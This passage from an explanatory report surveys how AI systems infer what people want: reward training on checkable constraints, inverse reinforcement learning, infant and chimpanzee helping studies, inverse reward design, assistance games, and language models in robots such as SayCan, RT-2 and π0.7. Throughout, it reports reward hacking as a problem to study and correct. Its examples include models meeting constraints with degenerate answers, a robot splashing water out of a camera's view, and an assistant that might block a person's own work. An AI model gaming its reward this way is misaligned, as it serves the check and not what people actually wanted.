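Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this trade-off across five small model set-ups. Training on the checks alone raised the share of constraints satisfied from 26.98% to 44.93%, but lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of ten. They found a similar pattern in large commercial models. When they changed a request to also require exactly five numbers in the answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00 for quality. It had scored 9.33 on the same request without the constraint, so it was clearly able to answer.

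A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem. In one of the small models, training with a coefficient of 0.001 raised constraint satisfaction from 22.22% to 41.44% but lowered quality from 3.98 to 2.16. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 kept quality at 3.98 but prevented nearly all of the improvement in constraint satisfaction, which reached only 23.00%.

Changing the reward worked better. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for replies that the original model rated as plausible answers to the request without its constraints. On average, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59. Guo and colleagues used a language model to check whether each reply fulfilled the intention behind the instruction, which cut the rate of shortcuts from 14.53% to 7.60%. Both methods rely on a model trained on human text to assess the part of the intended meaning that the program can't check.

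### Much longer training

Most of these experiments were short and used small models, so they are weak evidence about reward training that lasts many times longer. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) kept training a model with 7 billion parameters on checkable constraints, and its answers kept getting worse after the reward had stopped rising. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was down to 18 words, and some answers were just empty headings or one phrase repeated.

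Its score on a broader test of instruction following fell much less, from 39.2% to 37.4% by step 180. When the researchers also rewarded the content of the answers, the same model didn't develop these habits. What the reward covers may therefore matter more than how long training lasts.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting gives more reason for caution, because a longer run can move further from the pretrained model, especially without a penalty on that divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test models as large, or training runs as long, as those of leading companies. Steven Byrnes argues that enough reward training would dilute what a model learned from people, and these results can't rule that out. But developers can keep renewing the ability, as Lewis and colleagues did by continuing to train on human conversations.

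Long training will probably affect some parts of the ability more than others. If tasks arrive as written requests, a model has to read them correctly to earn its reward, so training should maintain that much comprehension. Its knowledge of unstated conditions is less protected when no score checks them. To detect a loss of that knowledge, which the easier method of counting commas would miss, researchers could give a model indirect replies like Juan's, and requests with unstated conditions, before and after a very long run of reward training.

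## Can a machine infer goals from behaviour and video, without language?

Language models learned most of what they know about people's purposes from text. But people also show what they want by what they do. If a man with his arms full of magazines bumps into a closed cabinet, anyone watching can see without being told that he wants it open. An agent trained on behaviour or video would have to learn from scenes like this what people want. Researchers have built methods that do this well in small, simple worlds. They have also proved that no amount of watching is enough without some initial assumptions about people.

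### Working back from a step to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three methods for calculating such a reward. They thought the methods could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help a scientist find out what a natural system is optimising. A machine that has worked out where a driver was going can plan another route when a road closes, which it could not do if it had only copied the driver's turns.

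Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the same idea to explain how people understand each other. In their account, an observer assumes that people choose efficient ways to reach their goals but sometimes make mistakes. Let $Q_g(a)$ be how good action $a$ is for someone with goal $g$, taking into account how far they would still have to go. The observer expects

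$$P(a \mid g) \propto e^{\beta Q_g(a)}$$

and, after seeing the action, infers

$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g)\,P(g).$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the person picks the better action.

Suppose a woman comes to a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to the kitchen (goal A) and the right branch to the garden (goal B), and the observer thinks the two goals equally likely. If she wants the kitchen, turning left is worth 2 units more to her than turning right. If she wants the garden, it is worth 2 units less. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that she turns left is

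$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1} \approx 0.88$$

if she wants the kitchen, and about 0.12 if she wants the garden. When she does turn left, the probability of the kitchen rises from 0.5 to $0.88/(0.88+0.12)$, or about 0.88. Another step that favours the kitchen as strongly would raise it to 0.98. This is the kind of calculation the pragmatic listener made about Ann's cookies, with steps in place of words, and background knowledge about the woman's habits would change the answer in the same way.

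To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze. They told the volunteers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, volunteers took the unused gap into account and gave a lower rating to a goal that the dot could have reached sooner through it. A model in which the dot has one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with the volunteers' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.97 when the model allowed the dot to change goals occasionally.

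However, a rule of thumb that picked whichever goal the dot had last moved towards did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. Most of the animations therefore couldn't show whether people were reasoning about plans or just following the dot's direction. But when the latest step was ambiguous and the whole route was not, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, as the planning models did, while the rule of thumb rated them about equal.

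Baker and colleagues also gave the models a great deal of help. They supplied the map and the three possible goals, and built in the assumption that the dot knew the map. Someone watching a stranger in a street has to guess all of this.

### Why watching isn't enough

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because if nothing matters to a person, whatever they do is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward behind it.

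Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguity disappears when the observer sees the person in different surroundings. A man who passes a bakery every morning may like the bakery or may be taking the shortest way to work. If roadworks make another route shorter, the observer can see whether he still goes past the bakery.

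Assumptions can rule out the zero reward. Ng and Russell chose the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin, and a zero reward gives no margin. Assuming that people's choices are somewhat random also rules it out. If nothing mattered to the woman in the corridor, she would turn left half the time, and ten left turns in a row would have a probability of about 0.1%. If she wanted the kitchen each time, the probability would be about 28%.

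Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a more serious problem. An observer usually doesn't know how good people are at getting what they want. The paper therefore describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$.

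Now define a reversed planner, $-p$, which treats any reward as the original planner would treat its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Reversing the reward as well gives

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

A woman who wants to reach the kitchen and chooses sensibly behaves exactly like a woman who wants to avoid it and chooses perversely. In the corridor example, switching between these descriptions changes the sign of both $\beta$ and $Q_g(a)$, which leaves their product and all the probabilities unchanged. More video wouldn't show which description is right, because both imply the same behaviour in every situation.

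Other strange explanations fit just as well. The table applies them to a man who burns his toast.

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Toast he can eat | Sensibly, but he is forgetful |
| Reversed | Toast he can't eat | He tends to defeat his own aims |
| Perfect | Exactly what he does at each moment, burnt toast included | Flawlessly |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed routine |

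The usual scientific remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, the perfect and indifferent explanations are among the simplest, since they need little more than a description of the man's behaviour. The reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the ordinary one, because it adds two minus signs.

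The ordinary explanation has to contain more information, because it includes which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to separate how much of each price came from wanting the item and how much came from the irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from examples like this that reasonable explanations are not among the simplest, but they state this only as a conjecture.

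Acting on the wrong explanation could do great harm. A machine that followed the reversed one would work to keep the woman out of the kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine decides to do, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

To choose between the explanations, the machine needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The most common one is that people choose well apart from random errors. This rules out the reversed explanation, but it leads to wrong conclusions when people repeat the same mistake. For example, someone might mean to go to bed each night but watch another episode instead. If each choice counts as strongly as the woman's left turn, after ten nights the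 machine's estimated odds that they prefer the episode reach $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to one.

Some researchers have built particular weaknesses into their models of people, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred a person's weaknesses and preferences together. This works better when the researchers choose the right weakness. But to choose it, they have to decide which behaviour is a mistake, and the machine didn't learn that from watching.

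The result also applies to speech, because speech is a kind of behaviour. A machine that hears "I meant to go to bed" still has to assume that people who say such things usually mean them. But with that assumption, it can identify the mistake directly from the sentence, which it can't do from ten nights of silent video.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and a test for machines

People often agree about what a stranger is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Some of these assumptions appear in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which six-month-olds treated simple human movements as directed at a goal and expected the person to keep pursuing it. Infants between six and twelve months old had similar expectations about shapes moving on a screen.

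Older infants also act on what they infer. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult seemed to need help. In one, a man dropped a marker and reached for it without success. In another, he bumped into a closed cabinet while trying to put magazines inside.

Each situation had a control version with nearly the same physical events but no problem to solve. For example, the man threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet while lifting magazines onto it. Twelve infants saw each version. An infant who simply liked handing things over or opening doors would have done so equally often in both.

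In six of the ten situations, the infants helped significantly more often when the man had a problem. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. In 84% of cases, they helped within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything about his problem. He never asked for help, and the infants got no reward or praise. They also recognised when he was using the wrong method. When he tried to get a spoon out of a box through a hole that was too small, infants took it out through a flap he didn't seem to know about.

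Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by people. Each had up to 13 chances to hand over an object that a person was reaching for, and 13 more in the control version.

| Chimpanzee | Helped when the person was reaching | Did the same in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | 5 | 0 |
| Alexandra | 10 | 3 |
| Annet | 9 | 0 |

The chimpanzees didn't help reliably with the cabinet or the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the remedy easier to see. But the failures don't show whether the chimpanzees didn't understand what the person wanted or understood and didn't care. In a later study, *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward. Other chimpanzees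 used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee get food.

The infants are imperfect evidence about learning without language, because an 18-month-old has heard a lot of speech. The chimpanzees are better evidence because they don't speak, though the three in the first study had been rewarded for handing over objects they were already holding. Both species also evolved in social groups, so they may have been born with some assumptions that a machine would lack.

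The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) turns this kind of research into a test for machines. It checks whether a system has five expectations about agents:

- They take efficient routes to their goals.
- They go on preferring objects they have sought before.
- Different agents can prefer different objects.
- They choose a goal they can reach over one they can't.
- They take intermediate steps, such as removing an obstacle, when a goal requires it.

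In each episode, the system watches eight trials that show how an agent behaves, then judges how plausible the agent's behaviour is in a final trial. None of the trials requires language. The score depends on whether the system rates the plausible version of the final trial above a matched implausible one.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a solution that works much like the models of Baker and colleagues. It assumes that agents have goals and differ in how efficiently they pursue them, then uses the eight trials to work out what a particular agent is like. Because the designers supplied that assumption, the result shows that a machine can apply an infant's expectations once someone has built them in, but not that it could have discovered them by watching.

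### A reward as a clue

Engineers can also use these methods to make a machine less literal. Mickey's broom treats its formula as a complete definition of what Mickey wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should instead treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and consider the situations the designer had in mind.

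In one example, Alice programs a robot with a formula that rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for choosing dirt paths over grass. She tests the robot on maps with only grass, dirt and targets. It later comes to lava, which the formula doesn't penalise because Alice never thought about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the places where she expects to use it. If $r^*$ is what Alice really wants and $\tilde r$ is the reward she writes, then

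$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V}.$$

Here $V$ is how good the resulting behaviour is in those places, judged by $r^*$. The test maps had no lava, so Alice would have been satisfied with the same formula whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore can't tell from the formula how she feels about lava.

The robot then plans for the worst of the rewards that remain likely. In an invented example, the robot loses 1 point per step, and crossing the lava saves four steps. Alice's true penalty for lava might be 0 or 10 points.

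| Route | Score if lava is harmless | Score if lava costs 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava, 6 steps | −6 | −16 | −16 |
| Around it, 10 steps | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that takes the formula literally crosses the lava, while one that considers the worst case goes around it, even without being told that lava is dangerous.

The method also works against a simple form of reward hacking. In another set of maps, the robot has two sensors that give the same terrain readings in every test but differ later. Alice's formula uses only one of them. The literal robot may go to a square that only that sensor identifies as a target. The cautious robot accounts for the possibility that Alice might as easily have meant the other sensor, so it looks for a target that both sensors identify. In the boat race, a cautious agent would likewise have looked for a way to both score points and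 finish the course.

In simulations with simple terrain labels, the cautious robot reliably avoided these failures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the robot received 50 measurements for each square, none of which directly indicated lava. It still avoided most of the lava when Alice's reward used the raw measurements. All the methods did worse when her reward relied on a classifier whose only labels were grass, dirt and target, because it could mistake lava for a target.

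A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will avoid good things too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask its designer about anything unfamiliar. The rewards the robot considers must also include the right one. If none of them penalises lava, lava will look safe even in the worst case. A language model would have an advantage because it would already have information about what lava does to robots.

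### What an unbroken vase shows

A machine can sometimes learn what people want before it sees them do anything. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a method that infers preferences from the state of a room when the machine first encounters it. If a vase stands intact where people walk, they have probably taken care to avoid it. Dust on the vase reveals little about what people want, because it collects without anyone doing anything.

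The method is to consider how the room could have reached its present state and work out which preferences would make that state likely. Suppose an owner who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it on any given day, while one who did care would never break it. If the owner didn't care, the vase would have only about a 4% chance of being intact after 30 days. If the machine began with even odds, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the owner cares to about 96%. Dust collects at the same rate in both cases, so finding dust doesn't change the odds.

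This helps with AI that obeys too literally, because someone who asks a robot to fetch a cup seldom adds that it shouldn't knock over the vase on the way. The robot can infer that from the state of the room, provided that keeping the vase safe took some effort. To do so, it must know how easily vases break and how people move about a room. The method also reveals little about harms that were never likely. For example, if a room has never flooded, the robot can't tell much about whether its owner minds floods, unless keeping the water out took work.

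### An assistant that has to guess the house

In the methods described so far, the machine first infers the person's goal and then acts on it. In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning while it works with the person. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the machine has to infer this from what the person does.

In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the person's real goal and not on their approval. It also has a reason to pay attention to corrections. If Mickey empties an overfull cauldron, his broom treats this as an obstacle and refills it, whereas a machine in an assistance game would take it as evidence that Mickey wanted less water.

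For years, researchers could solve only tiny games of this kind, with around ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A player and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the player can see the blueprint. The pair gain a point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly and lose one for each mistake. The assistant receives no messages and sees only the grid and the player's actions.

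A standard reinforcement learning method did badly. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

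One part of AssistanceZero's network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated building sessions. Another had the same training and was then tuned to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows how each did with a simulated player.

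| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because the recordings of the expert covered only nine building sessions.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the human expert, with the imitating assistant and with AssistanceZero, in varying orders. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

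Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra layer. Invented figures can show why one action was enough. Say the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the wall should be four blocks high and a 40% chance that it should be three. A player who wanted four would break a block from the top layer by mistake 1% of the time, and one who wanted three would break it on purpose 20% of the time. After seeing the block break, the assistant should give the lower wall a probability of

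$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.01} \approx 0.93.$$

Removing each of the other top blocks is now worth 0.86 points on average, so the assistant removes them all. The player literally indicated only that one block was wrong, but the assistant acts on what the player meant, without any words.

The assistant's performance also depended heavily on the assumptions about people used in its training. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player to train an assistant, and they tried eight. Two had learned only to maximise reward. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and they predicted people's actions poorly. Assistants trained with them did worst. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of real people, and the most successful of these finished 26% of a house in the same time.

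AssistanceZero therefore used no language, but it still relied on human data. It trained on houses that people had designed, with a simulated player that had learned from recordings of five human builders. Training also compared its guesses with the real blueprints, and no such blueprint exists for everything a person wants. A blueprint specifies every block in the grid, so the game has no equivalent of the dog that nobody mentioned.

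### From grids to video

These machines all receive structured data. The models of Baker and colleagues got the dot's position in a maze, and the Minecraft assistant got a list of blocks. Video is much harder to use because it consists of changing patches of colour, with nothing to mark where one action ends and another begins or what the person was trying to do. A robot also can't copy a person's movements exactly, because its body is different.

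One way around this is to ignore the movements and learn what progress looks like. A network can learn from many videos of people completing a task to score later frames higher than earlier ones. A robot then gets more reward as its camera view looks more like the later frames, so nobody has to write a formula for a tidy room or a full bucket.

A score learned this way has the same gaps as the videos. In videos of people filling buckets, the water rises and then the person stops. The floor almost never floods, so the network has almost no examples to learn from that a flood is bad. If it has learned mainly that more water means more progress, an overflowing bucket may get the highest score, and the robot will keep pouring, like Mickey's broom. Videos of accidents would help only if something in them showed that the people hadn't wanted the accident.

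Language can also enter a "video" system in less obvious ways. Some video datasets include written narration, and a network may learn from both. A system may also use an existing image network trained on captioned pictures. Someone who captions a picture "a woman pouring tea" mentions the tea and leaves out the wallpaper, so a network trained on millions of captions has already learned from people's words which parts of a scene matter.

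In other systems, a language model that accepts images is given the video and judges whether the task is done. Because that model has learned from text, the system's success shows little about what a machine could learn from video alone. A better test would compare two versions of the system that differ only in whether any part was trained on text.

### What actions hide and what words hide

Even perfect video of people's behaviour would give little information about prohibitions that nobody has had a reason to test. Most people have never had the chance to steer a robot into lava, so a recording of their lives would look the same whether or not they would mind. Inverse reward design can make a machine cautious in such cases, but it can't identify which unfamiliar things are harmful.

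Behaviour also shows only choices between options that people have had. The user of the Outcome Pump had probably never had to choose between a rescue that left their mother with burns and one that killed the family dog, so a record of their past behaviour would not show which they preferred, though they could say so in a sentence.

The reasons for a person's behaviour are also hard to see, and they affect what a helper should do next. Suppose a cook never uses peanuts. A little peanut oil may not matter if the cook dislikes the taste, but it could kill the cook's son if he is allergic. The cook may behave identically in both cases until a helper reaches for the oil. If the cook says "My son is allergic", the helper learns what to do about the oil and about many other foods that the cook has never had to refuse.

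Language has different weaknesses. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that a question's phrasing can influence their answers. People also tend not to mention what everyone takes for granted, although it may be visible in the state of the room. Some of what people want is easier to show than to describe. Few people could say how firmly to hold an egg, or how many extra minutes they would drive for a prettier route home. A month of their journeys would give a fair estimate of those extra minutes.

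## What do robots and game agents gain from a borrowed language model?

Builders can give a robot a network that has already learned from text, and teach the robot to move in some other way. The robot then doesn't have to learn what people want from their behaviour alone. Many of the leading general-purpose robots now work like this. We can't easily tell how much the text training helps, because each new system differs from the last in many ways at once. An experiment from 2020 comes closest to a controlled test of this.

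### Commands in people's own words

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill, Mokrá and colleagues trained agents in a simulated room with a bed, a tray and three small objects. The agent saw a low-resolution picture of the room, chose among 26 actions, and earned a point for carrying out a command such as "Put a mug on the tray". A program generated the commands from a template, using only 19 different words in total.

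The researchers then showed people a red object and a white bed or tray, and asked them to tell somebody, without mentioning the colours, to put the object on the bed or tray. Their instructions used 180 different words and included "Keep the cup in atub" and, for a toy train, "place the rail on tthe bed".

Some agents learned the meaning of words only from the template commands and the reward. Others processed each command with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on ordinary text. The researchers kept BERT fixed and used the reward to train only the rest of the agent. They also trained some agents on commands with occasional typos. The table shows how often each agent put the right object in the right place.

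| Agent | Template commands | Both nouns replaced with synonyms | People's own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placing | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| No text pretraining, typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, no typing errors | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| People controlling the agent | – | – | 69% |

When both nouns in a command were replaced with synonyms, no agent without text pretraining did better than chance. Such an agent could learn to put a train on a bed but could not reliably follow the same command when it mentioned a locomotive and a bunk. BERT represents "locomotive" much as it represents "train" because the two words appear in similar sentences. In an agent that uses BERT, the rest of the system therefore received an input similar to that of a command it already knew how to carry out.

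BERT alone wasn't enough. When trained without the typing errors, the agent in the table did worse on people's instructions than the best agent that had no text pretraining. Hill and colleagues suggest that it had learned to fit the template too closely. BERT's advantage was also smaller on an easier task, finding a named object, where the best agent with BERT scored 76% and the best without it 70%. Some of the instructions had no clear answer. One person asked for "a toy" on the bed when any of the objects could have been a toy, which helps explain why people scored only 69%.

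BERT is tiny by current standards, and these commands tested very little of the agent's ability to infer what a person leaves unsaid. The agent had to recognise that two phrases named the same object, which is a matter of literal meaning, but it did not have to work out a sensible place to put a mug, for example.

### Choosing among skills

A larger language model can help with requests that don't name an action. In 2022, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google built SayCan, which controlled a robot in an office kitchen. The robot had already learned a long list of skills, each with a short English description, such as "find a sponge".

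Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The language model estimates how likely each description is as the next step in a helpful answer. A separate network, which has learned from robots' attempts at these skills, estimates from the camera image whether each skill would work at that moment. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

$$\text{score}(k) = P_{\text{language}}(k \mid \text{request, steps so far}) \times P(\text{success} \mid k, \text{image}).$$

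Here $k$ is a skill. With invented figures, the first decision might look like this.

| Skill | Likely next step | Would work now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the bin | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The language model scores picking up the sponge highly, but no sponge is in view, so the robot looks for one first. When it finds the sponge, the chance of picking it up rises, and the robot chooses that skill next. The language model receives no images of the kitchen and can't work out how to grip a sponge, so a trained controller for each skill turns camera images into movements of the arm or wheels.

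In tests on about 100 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the job 74% of the time. With a weaker language model, the figures fell to 70% and 61%. Dividing completed jobs by suitable plans shows that the robot carried out 88% of its suitable plans with the stronger model and 87% with the weaker one. Changing the language model therefore affected how well the system interpreted requests but barely changed its motor skill.

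A fixed list of skills also keeps the robot from doing anything too surprising. But the robot can't carry out a request that requires a skill outside the list, however well the language model understands it. If nobody has taught the robot to use a watering can, it can't respond to "the plant looks thirsty" by watering the plant.

### Writing the program, or the reward

Code as Policies (2022), a system from another group at Google, avoids the fixed list by having the language model write a short program for each request. Engineers supply functions for recognising objects and moving one onto another, along with some example programs. Given "Stack the blocks on the empty bowl", the model writes code that lists the blocks and bowls in view, checks which bowl is empty, puts a block in it and stacks the rest on top. Ordinary control software then calculates how the arm should move.

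The model also has to supply details the words leave out. If someone tells the robot to move "faster", the program needs an actual speed, so the model has to choose one that suits the situation. A person can read the program before the robot runs it, which isn't possible with a network that produces movements directly.

Many skills, such as spinning a pen between the fingers, are too hard to write as a program. In Eureka (2023), by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, a language model instead writes a reward formula for training the skill. The model takes an English description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several candidate formulas. A program trains a simulated hand on each formula by reinforcement learning and reports how the training went, and the language model revises the most promising one. After several rounds, the simulated hand could spin a pen. Eureka's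 rewards worked better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

Eureka uses a language model to write the reward formula for training a controller. The language model has learned that people dislike floods, so it would probably add a penalty for them to Mickey's formula. But the controller can still exploit a gap in the formula.

Suppose the language model writes a reward formula that gives 10 points for a full cauldron, subtracts 5 if a camera detects water on the floor, and subtracts 0.05 for every second the job takes. Careful pouring takes 60 seconds and scores 7. Fast pouring takes 20 seconds but splashes water behind the cauldron, where the camera can't see it, and scores 9. Even though the language model understood the request, training will teach the robot to splash because its controller learns only from the formula.

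Eureka has some protection against this because it compares the trained controllers on a separate measure of success, which people wrote for each task, rather than on the reward formulas' own scores. This catches a bad formula only if people have defined success correctly, which is easy for spinning a pen and much harder for tidying a house.

### One network for words and movements

The dominant approach now is to train the language model itself to move a robot. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates robotics' "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a model that already handled text and images and trained it further on recordings of robots. Google wrote each movement as a short string of numbers giving the change in the gripper's position and angle and how far the gripper should open. The model could then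 predict movements the same way it predicted words.

Someone could put several toys on a table and ask RT-2 to "pick up the extinct animal". The network turned a picture and the words into a string of numbers, which a program converted into a movement. This repeated with a new picture each time until the robot held the dinosaur. The network had not learned the word "extinct" from the robot recordings. In situations unlike those in the recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and its predecessor, RT-1, 32%. RT-1 had no comparable pretraining, but it was also far smaller, so the difference can't be attributed to text alone.

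Systems of this kind are called vision-language-action models. They take images and an instruction and output robot movements, and most of them start from a pretrained model of text and images. One of the best documented is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*. (The company may have something better by now. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers customers its "latest models" without naming them.)

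In one test, people asked the robot to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", without mentioning a spoon. The main part of π0.7, with 4 billion parameters, began as a Google model that had learned from text and images. It processes the instruction together with the views from up to four cameras. A smaller network of 860 million parameters has access to the main part's internal activity and produces the next 50 small movements, which take one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them before taking the next batch.

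The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, could also pick up a spoon when asked for one, but they did significantly worse than π0.7 on the soup request and others like it, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". Both had also started from pretrained models of text and images. A borrowed language model was evidently not enough, and much of the improvement must have come from how the company trained π0.7 to use it.

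One change Ai and colleagues made was to add labels to the prompts, giving each training recording's speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. When they use the robot, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. π0.7 can therefore learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them, much as an ordinary language model gave truer answers when the prompt attributed them to a careful professor. On folding laundry, the version without labels could get worse as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while the version with labels kept improving.

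Another change was to give the robot a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model, trained on images and video from the web, generates this picture from the current view and the instruction. For the soup request, the picture might show the gripper holding the spoon. These pictures further improved π0.7's performance on indirect requests.

Game agents have developed similarly. Google DeepMind's SIMA 1 could follow short commands such as "Go to the campfire" in several video games, but it couldn't answer the player or reason about what it was doing. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes SIMA 1's successor, a small version of Google's Gemini model trained on recordings of people playing. SIMA 2 gets the same view of the screen as a human player and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can take a broad goal, work out the steps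 and discuss them with the player. The SIMA Team reports that it comes much closer to human performance than SIMA 1 did and can also play games it wasn't trained on.

### When the words go against habit

A robot with an excellent language model may still ignore what people tell it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) traces this to the training data. A one-minute recording at 50 movements a second contains 3,000 pairs of an image and a movement, but only one instruction. If the robot can usually tell from the image what to do, training does little to make it use the words.

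Bayes' rule separates the two influences. For a movement $a$, an image $v$ and an instruction $\ell$,

$$P(a \mid v,\ell) = P(a \mid v)\,\frac{P(\ell \mid v,a)}{P(\ell \mid v)}.$$

The first factor is what the robot usually does in such a scene, and the fraction adjusts this for the instruction. If every recording of a dirty table comes with the instruction to clear it, both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the instruction doesn't change the prediction. A network that ignored the instruction would predict these recordings as well as one that understood it.

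Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that went against the patterns in its training data. In that data, robots that cleared a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub for washing. The researchers then told the robot to do the opposite. The earlier models mostly struggled, but π0.7 did much better. In another test, the data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never back again. π0.7 could reverse this too, but the pictures of the intended result were critical to its success.

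These tests check whether a robot attends to an instruction, not whether it understands what the person wants. A waiter told to throw the dishes in the rubbish would probably look puzzled, and in most restaurants that would be a better response than obeying. In the experiment, the researchers did want the dishes in the rubbish, so the literal and intended meanings were the same. A home robot needs to tell whether someone is departing from habit on purpose or has said the wrong word.

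A robot that attends to words is much easier to correct. Nobody had recorded a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer for π0.7's training, and it would have failed if asked to do the whole job at once. But a person could talk π0.7 through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used these conversations to train a model to give such step-by-step instructions itself. On five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as it had with a person coaching it, and nobody had to guide its arms through any of the movements.

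### Knowing what to do and being unable to do it

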